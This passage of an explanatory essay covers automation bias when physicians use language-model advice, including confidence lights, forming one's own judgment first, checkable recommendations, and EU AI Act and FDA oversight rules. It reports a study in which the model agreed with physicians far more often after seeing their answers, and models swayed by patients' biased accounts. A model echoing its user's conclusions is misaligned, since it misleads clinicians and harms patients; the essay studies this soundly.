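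The size of the benefit also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Half of the recommendations in the trial contained errors. If the signal helped only with those, it raised scores on them by about 15 points. With a model that was wrong in one case in ten, the same effect would raise the average by only 1.5 points, and an average loss of 1.7 points on the other nine cases would cancel it. A red light on a correct recommendation could easily cause such a loss. The light could instead encourage physicians to accept good advice, which would increase the overall benefit.

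### When the confidence signal is wrong

The light is itself a decision-support system, so it can cause both kinds of error. A red light on correct advice may lead a doctor to reject it, and wrong advice without a red light may seem safer than it would if the light did not exist.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and the light turns red for 80 of the wrong ones and 90 of the correct ones. A doctor who checks only the 170 red cases will look at 80 of the 100 errors, which is an efficient use of time. But 20 errors remain among the other 830 recommendations, which the doctor has little reason to check. The Australian medical students who rarely looked up a medicine without an alert were in a similar position. Qazi and colleagues planned to keep a standard safety warning on the screen even with a green light, but such warnings have seldom made people check.

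The light was probably more accurate in the trial than it would be in a hospital. One of the three models that rated the recommendations was GPT-5.1 itself, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People had written the errors into the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was not rating its own mistakes, as it would be in ordinary use. The other two models are more independent, but they were trained on much of the same medical literature and may make some of the same mistakes. A fair test would use errors that the model made unprompted, as Spitzer and colleagues did in their study of radiologists.

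The thresholds create a different problem when the system is better than its user. Suppose ChatGPT is usually right 85% of the time, and the three models estimate an 80% chance that a particular recommendation is correct. The light would be red. But a doctor who is right about such cases only 60% of the time should still follow the recommendation unless she can find a specific fault in it. The red light should prompt her to look for one, but she may take it as advice to rely on her own judgment.

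### Judgment before advice

In several older experiments, people who formed their own opinion first were less likely to follow wrong advice. They had something to compare with the system's answer, and the two opinions were independent because software that read heart tests or mammograms could not access the doctor's opinion. A language model's answer may not be independent, because the user may have included their opinion in the prompt.

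*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared consulting a model before and after making a diagnosis, using 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a diagnostic partner. One group saw the model's answers before giving their own. The other group diagnosed the case with conventional resources, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and could then revise those answers. In both groups, the system could also produce a list of agreements and disagreements between the physician's answers and its own, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

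| | Model's opinion first | Physician's opinion first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
| Score before seeing the model's opinion | Not measured | 75% |
| Final score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Physicians who saw the model's opinion first did not have significantly different final scores from those who saw it later (3.0 points higher, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. They did significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

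This does not contradict the older experiments. GPT-4 averaged 87% on its own, so most of its advice was good, and seeing good advice early helps. Everett and colleagues added no errors to the advice and did not test how physicians in each group responded when it was wrong. Cabitza's doctors had also been more accurate when they saw AI output first, but more susceptible to its errors. Everett's groups also differed in more than the order, since physicians who gave their opinion first saw the comparison automatically, while the others had to ask for it.

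Physicians who made their own judgment before seeing the model's opinion could still be misled by it. After they saw it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%). Nearly all of the drops were one point out of four. As in many earlier studies, there was no control group that reconsidered the cases without advice.

More importantly, the model agreed with physicians more often when it had seen their answers, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case before considering them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list included all three of a physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen the physician's answers and 48% when it had. Agreement on all the recommended next steps rose from 24% to 52%.

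When a model partly repeats a physician's own conclusion, the physician may think that a second expert has reached it too. This removes much of the benefit of judging the case before consulting the model. It could even do harm, because agreement tends to make people more confident and less likely to look further.

The problem extends beyond physicians' opinions to patients' accounts. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models with simulated patients and found that biased accounts substantially reduced the models' diagnostic accuracy. Changing the models' instructions did little to prevent this, but using one model to talk to the patient and another to do the reasoning restored most of the lost accuracy.

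Having physicians judge first should therefore carry over if the software keeps the two opinions apart. The software could send the model only the facts of the case, save its answer, and then show it the physician's opinion for comparison. This is a simple change, but a physician who types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" into an ordinary chatbot does not get that separation.

Making a judgment before seeing an AI system's output does not ensure that people think carefully afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents first rated mammograms on their own. After seeing the system's output, they sometimes changed a rating because the system had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. But when they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the system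 more than their first judgment, so they had become more confident without necessarily finding anything new in the image.

Not every task can wait for the user to form an independent opinion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a system that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses while the doctor is still asking questions. The trial found a sign of overreliance. Doctors using such a system have no clear moment to form their own opinion first, so designers would have to create one, perhaps by withholding suggestions until the doctor enters a provisional diagnosis.

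### Making correct advice easier to use

Everett's trial is also relevant to underreliance, the more common error when a model is better than its user. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, and physicians with ordinary access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those without it. In Everett's trial, physicians gained 7 to 10 points with the customised system, although GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials.

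Everett and colleagues plausibly credit the collaborative design, but two simpler differences between the trials may also have contributed. A member of Everett's team showed physicians how to paste the whole case into the system, so the model had all the facts. Also, only 8% of the physicians in Everett's trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. A hospital might therefore get much of the gain by sending the full record to the model automatically.

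### Answers that are easier to check

Explanations reduced overreliance on older systems mainly when they made an answer easier to check than to work out. A language model's reasoning does not make its answer easier to check merely by being long or clear. Citations come closer, because a doctor can compare a claim with its source. But in the study of the dermatology system CORA, physicians often gave up a correct answer when they thought a citation supported a wrong one.

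Wang and colleagues designed their lung cancer system to show physicians what they should verify. It lists several possible treatments, the facts that could rule each one in or out, and what to do in either case. In one example, for a 68-year-old patient on continuous oxygen whose cancer seemed to have returned, the system ranked cautious local radiotherapy first, but only if further tests confirmed the recurrence and showed that the patient's lungs could tolerate treatment. Otherwise, it recommended a gentler treatment or supportive care.

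Like the earlier remedies that worked, this form of advice lets physicians check what they are told, because they can order a scan or a biopsy to find out whether a stated condition holds. It also resembles the status displays that did less harm than commands when an icing aid was wrong. Physicians who used the system improved most in the treatment options they considered and the conditions they set. But Wang and colleagues did not plant errors in the advice, so they did not test whether stating the conditions helps physicians reject bad advice. The advice can also omit a condition that matters.

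Critiquing may be more widely useful now than it was with older software, because a language model can comment on an ordinary clinical note, as Penda Health's software does in Kenya. But the loss of independence can weaken this remedy too, because a model that tends to agree with the diagnosis in the note will raise fewer objections than it should. The clinician may then take the lack of objections as approval.

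### Why the old error rates do not carry over

The same mechanism can produce very different numbers of errors with old and new systems. In Dratsch's study, for example, the radiologists' accuracy after a wrong suggestion depended on the images and errors that the researchers chose, so it does not predict how often a physician will follow a language model's mistake.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. Suppose that physicians give up a third of their correct answers when a system contradicts them. If an older system makes 100 errors on fairly easy cases, and physicians would have been right in 60 of them, they will lose 20 correct answers. If a better system makes 100 errors on harder cases, and physicians would have been right in only 15, they will lose five. They are misled just as easily by the better system, but they start out wrong in 85 of the 100 cases instead of 40, and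 comparing their own answer with the system's may not help them find the right one.

Rates of automation bias also differ between groups of users. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging* reports an experiment in which 20 radiology residents at two levels of training read written case descriptions with risk estimates from a language model. The odds of automation bias among the more experienced residents were about a tenth of those among their juniors (odds ratio 0.09). The sample was small, so the true difference could be much smaller, but a rate measured in one group is a poor guide to the rate in another.

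Even a system's accuracy may not carry over from one hospital to another. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in clinical use when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Results from clinics can also look quite different from results on paper. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors who received a chatbot's assessments simply copied them. A statistical classifier could not tell those doctors' notes from those of doctors who worked without the chatbot, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment. The paper presents this as compelling evidence against direct copying. It does count against wholesale copying, but occasional acceptance of a wrong assessment would barely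 affect such a comparison. The notes could also have been similar because the chatbot usually agreed with the doctors.

A hospital should therefore use the older research to choose remedies and measure the error rates itself. To measure them, it can give its own staff cases in which the model is wrong, including some of the model's real mistakes, and compare their answers with those of colleagues who work without the model.

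### What regulators took from the research

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, explicitly mentions automation bias. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. The Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

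These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that are already regulated, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Medical devices with AI remain in the high-risk category, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* by the law firm Taylor Wessing, so most medical systems have until August 2028 to comply.

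In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January, which had replaced a 2022 version, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes.

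Software that analyses medical images or heart tracings remains a medical device. Other software is exempt only if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on them. The FDA interprets this condition partly in light of automation bias, which it says causes errors of commission and omission. It recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it uses and how well it performed in tests. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected patient information.

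| What regulators ask for | Closest remedy in the research | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users can remain aware of automation bias (EU) | A lesson about automation bias | A third fewer commission errors among students but no fewer omission errors; no effect on professional pilots |
| Users can disregard or override the output (EU) | Nearly every experiment allowed this | Overreliance occurred anyway |
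| Users can review the basis for a recommendation (US) | Explanations | Little protection unless they made the answer easier to check |
| Output points out missing or unexpected data (US) | Confidence signals for each case | Helped pilots and physicians, but not people choosing a drug plan |

The duties match the researchers' description of the problem better than they match the remedies that worked. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, telling participants about their legal duty to check the ratings did not significantly increase checking, which is a particular warning for Europe.

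Article 14 has one stricter rule, which covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This is better than having two people share a screen, as Skitka's crews did, provided each person actually examines the match independently.

The FDA's strongest point is that a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's advice, so it does not exempt software meant for such decisions. National Law Review notes that in the 2026 guidance the FDA moved most of its discussion of urgent decisions to the condition about independent review, where the research suggests it belongs. The FDA also states that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. That claim is too firm, because the experiments on time pressure had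 mixed results, but it is still sensible to scrutinise software more closely when its users cannot check it.

The FDA's approach to single recommendations has less support. The agency generally expects exempt software to offer options, though it does not intend to enforce this where only one option is clinically appropriate. A list of options does not necessarily protect users, and in Spitzer's study a list seemed to mislead radiologists more than a single diagnosis did.

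Summaries of patients' records may receive too little attention. The FDA's examples of software that can be exempt include software for patient data reports and discharge papers. But describing how a language model works would not help a doctor notice what its summary left out. Linking each statement to the record would expose false statements but not omissions.

Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance requires a developer to show that users notice wrong output. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. A more direct rule would require developers to give typical users a set of cases with known errors and report how many the users caught with and without the system. Researchers have used this method since the 1990s, and it would test any remedy a developer chose.
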